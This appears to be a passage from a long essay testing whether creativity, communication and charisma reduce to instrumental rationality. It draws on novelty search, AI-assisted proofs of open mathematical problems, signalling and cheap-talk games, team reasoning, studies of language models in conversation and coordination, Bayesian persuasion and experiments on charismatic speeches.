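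The other reply is that Lehman and Stanley wanted robots that reach the exit, checked every robot for this, and chose novelty as a means to that end. On this view, seeking novelty was the instrumentally rational policy. I. J. Good's standard, which takes into account the time and effort of deliberation, would also favour it. The reply is correct as a way of judging the policy, since the reason to prefer seeking novelty is that it succeeded 39 times out of 40.

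Instrumental rationality adds very little as an explanation. Someone following the rule "Use whatever policy reaches the goal most often" would have chosen closeness to the goal before the experiment and novelty after it. To be useful, the rule needs a condition, such as that novelty works when the obvious measure is misleading and there are only a few ways to be new. The third maze supports this condition. With two walls removed, a robot can keep being novel forever by wandering across empty ground, and novelty search nearly always fails. But people discovered the condition by running mazes, and it doesn't follow from the definition of rationality. Somebody also had to decide to define a robot's behaviour by its final position, though this choice mattered less than one might think, because novelty search did about as well when behaviour was defined by 200 points along the robot's route.

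In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley go further and suggest that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps that lead to them. Maze experiments are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and mathematics now offers a harder test.

### Open problems in mathematics

A machine can't copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, and a proof checker can confirm that its solution is right. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI built on this basis. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom considered them the hardest and most interesting, and thought a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Models must answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check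 every step of a proof.

Given one attempt at each of the 68 problems and a budget of $300 per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and it solved 5 in all. This cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem, and 172 of the attempts were on problems it never solved. The test is harder than plain mathematics because solutions must be written in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, OpenAI's model wrote an 18-page proof, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

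By 29 October the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, written by an unreleased model and arranged in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. That is about one group for every eleven problems, though a group may answer more than one problem.

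The 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released are slow to check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

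A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt either. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

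The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a Lean community blog post by the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library, declared it correct.

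Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced" him near the end. In Boden's terms, carrying Stepanov's method over to whole numbers is combinational creativity, because it draws an analogy. It is hard to tell whether the rest explores known territory or transforms it because, as the Fields medallist James Maynard remarks in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understands the proof.

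These results count against the strongest reading of Lehman and Stanley's claim, since people set the machines ambitious objectives and the machines reached some of them. But the machines also drew on a large literature. The number theorist Ana Caraiani, cited in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, calls the Riemann proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people had built. One of those people, Stepanov, was proving something else. The stepping stones may have to come from people with other aims, even if someone who pursues the goal directly can then use them.

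People also posed most of the problems that the machines worked on. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the release, and suspect that the model posed them itself. Infobae notes that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

### New ideas that look alike

Most fields have no proof checker, so researchers have to ask experts to judge an idea, and an idea that experts like may still fail when it is tried. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 language-processing researchers and a language model write up research ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas were the model's, gave them an average of 5.64 for novelty on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.84 for the humans' ideas. Most of the humans had thought of their idea on the spot, so these were probably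 not their best ideas.

Si and his colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both groups, assigned at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, which erased the model's lead and put the human ideas ahead on several measures. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by AI. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. A reviewer who doesn't know the original work will give such a proposal a high score for novelty.

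These studies used models from around 2024, and the mathematical results show that newer ones can develop some ideas into checked results. The sameness of model output may be harder to fix. When Si and his colleagues had their model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range further, as it did with the openings of answers to maths problems.

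Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories by writers who could get up to five ideas to be about 8 per cent more novel than stories written without help. But the stories written with help were also more like one another, which judging each story on its own would not have revealed.

### How the four reductions fare

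Instrumental rationality works as a standard for judging creative ideas when somebody has a definite problem. The baker's thought about the salt was good because it saved her bread, and novelty search was good in the hard maze because it got robots out. The standard works less well for ideas whose value lies outside the thinker's own goals. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh, who sold one painting. If van Gogh wanted to make a living, his ideas served him badly, but they were still creative. He could hardly have had the goal of painting those pictures before he had the ideas for them, even if one calls that his real goal.

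Reduction as description works separately for the baker's choices before and after she thought of the salt, because an observer can fit a model of utilities and probabilities to each period. Neither model describes the step from one to the other, because that step isn't a choice among listed options. Her decision to spend an hour looking for other causes is a choice, though, and a model can explain it by including a catch-all hypothesis.

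Instrumental reasoning explains part of creative work. Alpöge knew which step of Stepanov's proof would fail for whole numbers, so he had a definite end in mind when he looked for a substitute for it. Knowing that end told him what the substitute had to do, but he still had to think of one. In the maze, novelty search got robots to the exit using a score that didn't depend on where the exit was.

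The evidence for reduction as production is stronger than it was a few years ago, because models trained by imitation and reward have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from reward. This kind of training also suits proofs better than metaphors, because a metaphor such as comparing time to a river would have to score lower after many writers had used it.

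## Communication

An ordinary word is useful only because other people use it in the same way. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how people could agree on the use of words before they had a language. His answer assumes only that agents want things and learn how to get them.

### Signals without a dictionary

In a signalling game of the kind Lewis described, a café owner stands at the door and sees whether the next guests want coffee or lunch. Her cook can't see the guests, but he can see her raise her left or right hand, though neither signal has a meaning at first. He then starts the coffee machine or the grill, and both of them are better off if his choice matches what the guests want.

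She has four policies: left hand for coffee and right for lunch, the reverse, always left, and always right. He also has four, which makes 16 pairs of policies. If coffee and lunch are equally likely, two pairs succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other 12 succeed half the time. Each of the two perfect pairs is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If they have settled on left for coffee, the left hand means coffee, and they keep to this because it gets them what they want.

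In a clear student paper on the debate, *Essay on “Is Language a Game?” by Joseph Heath*, Vesperoni (2010) praises Lewis for explaining meaning as a convention that people could reach by trial and error. In 2009 Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved that two players with two situations to tell apart will, with probability 1, end up with a perfect code if they become more likely to repeat whatever worked. With three or more situations, the players can get stuck with a code that fails to distinguish some of them.

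The game also has bad equilibria. If the owner always raises her left hand and the cook always makes coffee, neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this babbling, because the signal carries no information.

### Meaning more than one says

The official asks the café owner whether her neighbours have agreed to the tables, and she answers, "Some of them have." He concludes that some have not, although her sentence would also be true if they all had. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in lectures in 1967. People in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. If all the neighbours had agreed, "all of them" would have been more informative and no harder to say. She knows the facts and is trying to help, so presumably they have not all agreed.

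Grice wanted to show that talking is a form of purposive, rational behaviour. But he required only that a listener be able to work out by inference what a speaker implies, and allowed that she might grasp it at once. His account is about what justifies that inference, and it would be true even if nobody went through the steps.

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into arithmetic, now known as the rational speech act model. A speaker wants to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. She may say one word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the two blue objects a probability of 0.5 each, and one who hears "circle" is certain. The speaker chooses her word according to how likely it is to lead such a listener to the right object:

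S(w | o) = L(o | w)^α ÷ Σ over w′ L(o | w′)^α

Here L(o | w) is the probability that the literal listener gives to object *o* after word *w*, and α sets how strictly the speaker sticks to the best word. With α at 1, her chances of using each word are:

| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
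| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A cleverer listener, who reasons about this speaker, hears "blue" and compares the probability that the speaker would say it if they meant the square, 1/2, with the probability if they meant the circle, 1/3. Scaled to add up to 1, these give the square 0.6 and the circle 0.4. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". If α is 2, the square's probability is about 0.71, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

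The model closely predicted how people divided their bets among objects like these. One of its inputs was how likely people thought each object was to be the one a speaker meant, before they heard a meaningful word. Frank and Goodman had to measure this by asking other people, who heard the speaker use a word from a language they didn't know, which object the speaker meant.

Somebody also has to list the words the speaker might have used. In the official's case, if the list includes "some but not all", an owner whose neighbours were divided could have said that, so "some" no longer suggests that they were divided. Linguists have proposed several reasons for leaving the phrase off the list, such as its length. Like expected utility, reasoning about what a speaker meant works well once the list is complete.

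### Talk between people who want different things

The owner in Grice's example is trying to help the official, but she may want more chairs than he wants to allow. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much she can then credibly tell him through cheap talk. These are messages that don't bind anyone, and sending them doesn't in itself make the sender better or worse off.

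Suppose the café will have between 0 and 100 customers at its busiest, with every number equally likely as far as the official knows. Only the owner knows the true number. The official wants to permit exactly one chair per customer, while the owner always wants 10 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the number of chairs permitted and the number they want.

She can't credibly report the exact number. If he believed her, she would add 10, so he would subtract 10, and then she would add 20. But she can credibly say "quiet" for fewer than 30 customers and "busy" for 30 or more. He responds with the average for each, 15 chairs or 65. If she expects exactly 30 customers, she wants 40 chairs, halfway between 15 and 65, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. With fewer customers she prefers to say "quiet" and with more she prefers "busy", so she has a reason to use the words honestly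 even if she doesn't value honesty.

The largest number of distinct messages is the largest *N* for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where *b* is the difference in what they want as a share of the whole range, here 0.1. If she wanted only 5 extra chairs she could use three messages, and if she wanted 1 extra she could use seven. If she wanted 25 or more, nothing she said would be worth listening to. Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, suggests thinking of a message's meaning in such games as the information it conveys. "Busy" would then mean 30 to 100 customers, whatever the dictionary has.

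When Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang ran the game in a laboratory in 2006, senders revealed more information and receivers trusted them more than the theory predicts. One way to reconcile the theory with these results is to change the players' preferences slightly. Vesperoni mentions a model by Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull in which players care about outcomes first, and avoid lying when the outcomes are equal. Such players prefer some acts for their own sake, so their rationality is no longer purely instrumental.

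### Where best responses run out

In the game Hi-Lo, the players have no conflict of interest. Two players who can't talk each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Nearly everybody chooses A, and choosing B seems absurd.

Yet the assumption that both players are rational, and know it, doesn't lead to A. If *p* is the chance that your partner chooses A, then A is worth 2*p* to you and B is worth 1 − *p*, so you should choose A if *p* is above 1/3. But your partner faces the same problem, so *p* depends on what she expects you to do. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, review the usual arguments for choosing A. One is to give each of your partner's choices a probability of 0.5, since you know nothing about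 them, which makes A worth 1 and B worth 0.5. But if this argument were sound, your partner would follow it too and choose A for certain, which contradicts the 0.5. Caring about your partner doesn't help either, because you both always get the same amount, so any weighted average of your payoffs leaves the game unchanged.

A conversation beforehand would help in Hi-Lo. Someone who planned to choose B would want you to choose B as well, so she would have no reason to say "I'm choosing A." In some other games, talking first doesn't help. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if they both hunt hares. If only one goes after the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8 from hunting hares. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out that a hunter who plans to hunt hares still gains if his partner goes after the stag, because he gets 8 instead of 7. He would therefore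 promise to hunt the stag whatever he intended, so his partner learns nothing from the promise.

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed around 1960 that people can solve, without talking, coordination problems that are harder than Hi-Lo. Asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Two people choosing at random would match once in a hundred tries, and the prize is the same for every number, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer these three. They are focal points, options that stand out to both players. Gold and Colman accept that salience may explain what people do, but deny that it gives a rational player a reason to do it. The fact that 50 stands out gives you a reason to choose it only if you expect your partner to choose it, and she has a reason to choose it only if she expects you to.

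### Asking what we should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden answered that a player in Hi-Lo can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will do?" The pair does best if both choose A, so she chooses A. With this team reasoning, she can find the best combination without estimating what her partner will choose.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when team reasoning is sensible. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. For Bacharach, a player who thinks as a member of the team maximises the team's payoff. If that payoff is the sum of what the members get, she should cooperate even when the other player is certain to defect, because the pair then gets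 5 rather than 2, although the defector gets all of it. Sugden thinks team reasoning should benefit each member, and that nobody should engage in it without assurance that the others will too.

A rival explanation is that people think only a step or two ahead. Someone who expects her partner to choose at random will pick A in Hi-Lo, and someone who expects her partner to reason that way will pick A too. Nicholas Bardsley, Sugden and colleagues tested the two explanations in Amsterdam and Nottingham in 2010. Participants had to pick any option from a list, guess another person's choice, or try to choose the same option as a partner. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the average scores. A score is the chance that two participants match, multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1.

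| Instruction | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.18 |

If people coordinated by predicting what a partner would naturally pick, they should agree about as much when guessing that pick as when trying to match. They nearly did in Nottingham, but in Amsterdam agreement rose sharply only when people were trying to match, which fits team reasoning better. Bardsley and his colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

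One can also try to explain the choice of A without team reasoning by changing the payoffs, but this changes the game. If each player gets 1 when both choose A and 0 otherwise, A is never worse than B, so ordinary reasoning favours it. Changing the payoffs in this way could reproduce the predictions of any theory, much as one can invent a utility function for any behaviour.

Team reasoning is still instrumental, because people who use it look for the best means to an end, but it leaves open whose end that is. The philosopher Susan Hurley suggested that an individual might join a group because she sees that it can bring about things she prefers. Gold and Colman reply that this assumes the individual's point of view is the one that counts. A person is also a series of selves at different moments, who have to cooperate if she is to save money or finish a degree, and most people would not judge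 her life from the standpoint of her self at one moment. Gold and Colman doubt that instrumental rationality can settle which standpoint to take, since it presupposes an agent with goals.

### Habermas's argument

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks that communication resists reduction to instrumental rationality even more deeply. As Metapsychology's *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* explains, he distinguishes strategic action, in which people try to advance their own interests, from communicative action, in which they try to reach an understanding. If the official tells the café owner to leave two metres of pavement for wheelchairs, she can ask whether two metres is enough, whether he is entitled to demand it, and whether he means it or is hinting at a bribe. If she agrees because of his answers, they have reached an understanding, whereas getting her to agree by threatening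 a fine would be strategic action.

Vesperoni's summary of the argument comes down to these steps:

- *Justification*: an utterance has meaning only if the speaker takes on a commitment to justify it when challenged.
- *Three claims*: in speaking, she claims that what she says is true, that it is right by the relevant norms, and that she is sincere.
- *Norms*: the claim to rightness commits her to acting on those norms.
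- *Outcomes*: an agent who chooses acts only for their outcomes would act on a norm only when it paid, which is not a commitment.
- *Conclusion*: since utterances do have meaning, people who communicate are not agents of that kind.

Habermas also argues that strategic talk is parasitic on honest talk. The applicant who invented a sick child got her permit because most people who mention a sick child have one. This is true, but it does not show that honest talk is more than instrumental. Forged banknotes depend on genuine ones in the same way, and people still spend genuine ones for their own purposes.

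Rational-choice theorists can use Lewis's game against *Justification*, since the owner's left hand means coffee even though she has not undertaken to justify anything. Against *Outcomes*, they can argue that keeping one's word is often in one's interest. If a baker could gain 30 by lying about one delivery, and honest dealing is worth 5 a week to him, he does better to be honest as long as he expects more than six more weeks of business. This explains honesty towards regular customers well, but it doesn't explain why a traveller gives honest directions in a town he will never visit again.

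Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher sympathetic to Habermas, thinks Habermas's conclusion is right but his argument for it is poor. In *What is a Validity Claim?* (1998), Heath complains that Habermas never precisely defined the claims that speakers are supposed to make. His own argument, in *Is Language a Game?* (1996), uses game theory to show the limits of a game-theoretic account of language. In Lewis's game, a signal has meaning because the players' interests agree. If the owner and the cook became rivals, he would ignore her hand signals, and on Lewis's account they would then mean nothing. But a sentence can keep its meaning after it loses its credibility. An official who doesn't believe in the sick child still understands exactly what the applicant has told him.

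Even if a game theorist assumes from the start that words have fixed meanings, the babbling equilibria remain, because a listener may ignore words he understands. Joseph Farrell proposed ruling out any equilibrium in which a player could profit from a new expression that the listener would have good reason to believe. This removes babbling but leaves some very simple games with no equilibrium. Vesperoni reports Heath's conclusion that language depends on people following norms for their own sake. This reverses Habermas's account, which derives commitments from language.

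Heath's point about lies shows that a word's meaning can't depend on one game, but not that it depends on norms. Children learn words in thousands of mostly cooperative exchanges, and a listener who has formed a habit this way will still understand a word when somebody uses it to deceive him. The missing equilibria are weaker evidence, since Farrell's test may be at fault. But following a habit, like following a norm, isn't the same as working out a best response, and payoffs alone don't determine which of many equally good codes people use.

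Heath's later work *Following the Rules* (2011) extends rational choice theory so that rules limit what an agent may do. One could instead count "having kept my word" as an outcome with high utility. The honest traveller would then also be maximising utility, but only because the description of the outcome now includes the act.

### Models in conversation

Language models learned words, and the norms for using them, from human text. They seldom fail in conversation for lack of vocabulary. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave models tasks they usually do well, but revealed each task a piece at a time. In one, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asked only how long it would take him to be ready for the snowball fight, and gave the figures in later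 messages.

Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39 per cent worse when they got a task over several messages than when they got it all at once. Splitting a task over two messages was enough to lower performance. A model's best attempts at a task got only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks for two models that also received reminders.

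| How the model got the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Breaking the task into pieces did little harm when the models received all the pieces at once. Models went wrong mainly by guessing at information they had not yet been given, offering a full solution too early, and then building on it. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, and their longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. A person who hears "How long before he's ready?" would ask "Ready for what?", a quick and very useful question.

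The simulated users were more orderly than real ones, and the most capable models in the study were from early 2025, so current models may cope better. The cause of the loss is also disputed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misjudge what the user intends rather than lack ability, and report that a method for correcting these misjudgments considerably reduced the loss. This fits the finding that the models' best attempts stayed fairly good, but judging what someone intends is a large part of being able to converse.

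People often misunderstand each other and put it right. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone began to repair a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that 418 of 11,800 dialogue turns (about 3.5 per cent) in a sample of transcribed British speech led to a request for clarification. Users of language models do much of this repair themselves. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) describes how they rephrase a request, correct the model directly, or give up and start a new conversation. Starting again makes sense, because GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the full list of facts in a fresh conversation, but 76.6 when it got the same facts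 at the end of a muddled one.

Models do better at finding focal points, at least with each other. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, models from Meta's Llama family scored 2.24 and 2.50, compared with 1.85 and 2.18 for people. A mixture of models from different families did clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Much of the agreement comes from the models' similarity to each other, since the Llama models scored 2.02 and 2.21 even when they only had to pick an option, with no partner to match.

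Models that agree with each other may still fail to agree with people. People trying to coordinate on one of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario mostly chose Florida. Models encouraged to choose the odd one out nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly long justifications and then chose whatever came first in the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. When told to choose as people from Nottingham would, the models became much better at agreeing on Saturday night as a time to meet, but this didn't lead them to Florida.

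### What remains of the reductions

Reduction as standard works for the owner's raised hand, because she and the cook want the same thing and can tell whether they got it. It also works for a liar, if we ask only whether her words served her. It works less well for a conversation in which the speakers may change their minds about what they want. If the owner talks to a neighbour about noise and comes to think he is right, she has failed to get her late opening hours, yet the conversation may have gone as well as it could. We can add mutual understanding to her goals, but then she has to be willing to give up some of the others for a good reason, so the goals she started with no longer determine what counts as success.

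Reduction as description works well for communication. The rational speech act model makes predictions about bets, and those predictions could have turned out false. In Hi-Lo, choosing A is the best response for anyone who expects the other player to choose A with a probability above 1/3, but the reduction doesn't explain why everybody expects A.

Reasoning from goals to means describes what we do when a remark puzzles us and we work out why someone would have made it. This reasoning doesn't produce the sense that Florida stands out, and the models that reasoned longest about what stands out ended up picking the first item on the list.

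The proof by Argiento and colleagues supports reduction as production for very simple codes, since it shows that reward alone is enough for two players to develop a shared signal. Nobody has shown that reward alone would give them a language. When a model already has a language, training that rewards single answers gives it no practice at waiting for the other person to finish explaining. Rewarding a model only at the end of a long conversation would be a fairer test.

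## Charisma and persuasion

Persuasion is changing what another person believes or does, and someone can understand a speaker without being persuaded. The café owner persuades the neighbouring shopkeepers when she shows them her figures and they agree to apply jointly for a permit. If, a year later, they join her in opposing a new parking scheme before she has given any reasons, they are following her rather than her evidence, which is closer to what we mean by charisma.

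The sociologist Max Weber made the word "charisma" part of social science. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) distinguishes rational, traditional and charismatic authority. A permit official has rational authority because the law creates his post, and a king has traditional authority because his family has always ruled. A charismatic leader has authority because followers believe he has exceptional, perhaps superhuman, powers. Weber associated such leaders with times of distress, and thought bureaucracy takes over as their effect fades.

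*Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism, and that Weber thought so too. If that is right, charismatic authority is a status, like popularity, and we have to explain whatever skill leads people to grant it.

### Charisma and the brain

People sometimes object to theories of intelligence that charming politicians and pop stars do better in life than clever people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book warning about superhuman AI. By "intelligence" they mean whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. They count charisma as part of intelligence because it results from processes in the brain, just as engineering skill does, even if a charming person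 doesn't consciously control them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine could master engineering but that charm must come from something other than cognition, because it shows that charisma is cognitive. It doesn't show that charming people work out means to ends. Human brains also produce grief at a funeral and laughter at a pun, and neither is a choice of means. "Intelligence" in this wide sense covers everything the human brain adds, including means-ends reasoning. Bostrom's narrower sense covers only prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so charisma could be part of intelligence in the wide sense but not in the narrow one. And if followers grant charisma by recognising it, some of the relevant processes happen in their brains, not the leader's.

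### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

Economists have a precise theory of one kind of persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether someone can gain by persuading a perfectly rational listener who knows what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty are equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

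If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If he establishes the truth every time, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent:

| Defendant | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the odds are exactly even, but a slightly more accurate investigation would make guilt more likely than innocence and lose the prosecutor very few convictions.

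He can't do better than this. A result may raise or lower a rational judge's probability of guilt, but on average it must stay where it started:

Σ over μ τ(μ) × μ = 0.3

Here μ is the probability of guilt she assigns after seeing a result, and τ(μ) is the chance that she ends up with that probability. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She convicts only if μ is at least 0.5, so if she convicts a share *c* of defendants, 0.5*c* can't exceed 0.3, and *c* can't exceed 0.6.

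Good's theorem implies that free evidence can't make the judge worse off, but here it doesn't make her better off either. She would be right 70 per cent of the time if she acquitted everyone. With the investigation, she is right in all of the 40 per cent of cases where she acquits and in half of the 60 per cent where she convicts, which is again 70 per cent. The prosecutor gets the whole benefit. He succeeds because he can't lie about the result. If he could, his report would be cheap talk, and she would ignore it.

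The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes at the start. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. That fits a guilt rate of 20 per cent, if half the people it convicts are guilty and everyone it acquits is innocent. It also fits a rate of 70 per cent, if everyone it convicts is guilty and so are half the people it acquits. If he uses the investigation above when the judge's starting probability of guilt is really 0.2, an incriminating result raises it only to about 0.37, so she never convicts. Establishing the truth would have won him 20 per cent of his cases.

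In this theory, the prosecutor's voice and manner don't affect the verdict, provided that the judge hears the result. So the theory explains persuasion by evidence very well, but it gives charisma no role.

### Charisma as a signal

In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) complain that researchers usually define charisma by its effects. If a charismatic leader is defined as someone who profoundly affects followers, no experiment could show that charisma has no effect. They propose defining it as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". In economics, a signal is a visible action people take partly to inform others, for example about their ability or values.

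On this definition a leader can be charismatic without influencing anybody. People follow her only if they also accept the values she expresses, so some may love her while others loathe her. Wilms, Bastardoz and colleagues point out in *Are we on the same page?* that this condition is a central assumption of the theory, but that researchers hadn't tested it causally.

What does a charismatic speaker actually do? Antonakis, d’Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, work with a list of twelve tactics. Nine are verbal:

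- metaphors
- rhetorical questions
- stories and anecdotes
- contrasts
- lists of three
- expressions of moral conviction
- putting the group's feelings into words
- ambitious goals
- confidence that the group can reach them

The other three are gestures, facial expressions and a lively voice. People can learn these tactics, which makes charisma less mysterious but raises a problem for the idea that it signals ability. A signal reveals ability only if able leaders can send it more easily than others can. If a weekend course could teach any manager to speak in metaphors, her staff could infer little about her ability from hearing them. The 2016 review leaves open whether able leaders learn the skill more easily.

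### Envelopes for a children's hospital

To test whether the tactics change what people do, Antonakis and colleagues hired temporary workers in Birmingham to prepare a children's hospital's fundraising letters at home. Before the workers left, an actor gave each group a five-minute speech about the campaign. The charismatic and standard versions were equally long and had much the same content, but the charismatic one used 44 verbal tactics in 48 sentences, and the standard one used 16 in 41. A third set of workers heard the standard speech and earned a bonus of 12 pence for each envelope beyond 220.

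Workers who heard the standard speech returned 231 envelopes on average. Those who heard the charismatic speech returned 271, and those with the bonus returned 278. Style alone raised output by about 17 per cent, nearly as much as the bonus, and spot checks found no loss of quality. But only 106 workers took part, in 15 sessions, and the effect of charisma falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance when the analysis allows for workers in the same session influencing each other. It is also unclear why the speech worked. People who watched recordings online found the charismatic version more charismatic, but it didn't make the job seem more meaningful to them or stir different emotions.

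In the next experiments, students played a game in a laboratory in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common pot. Each point in the pot earned every player in the group 0.4 points, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed all their points, but each player earned the most by contributing none. Before the first round, the students watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute. The table shows the average number of points they contributed per round.

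| How they watched | Standard speech | Charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with gifts also benefiting a children's hospital | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together, with gifts also benefiting a children's hospital | 13.6 | 16.1 |

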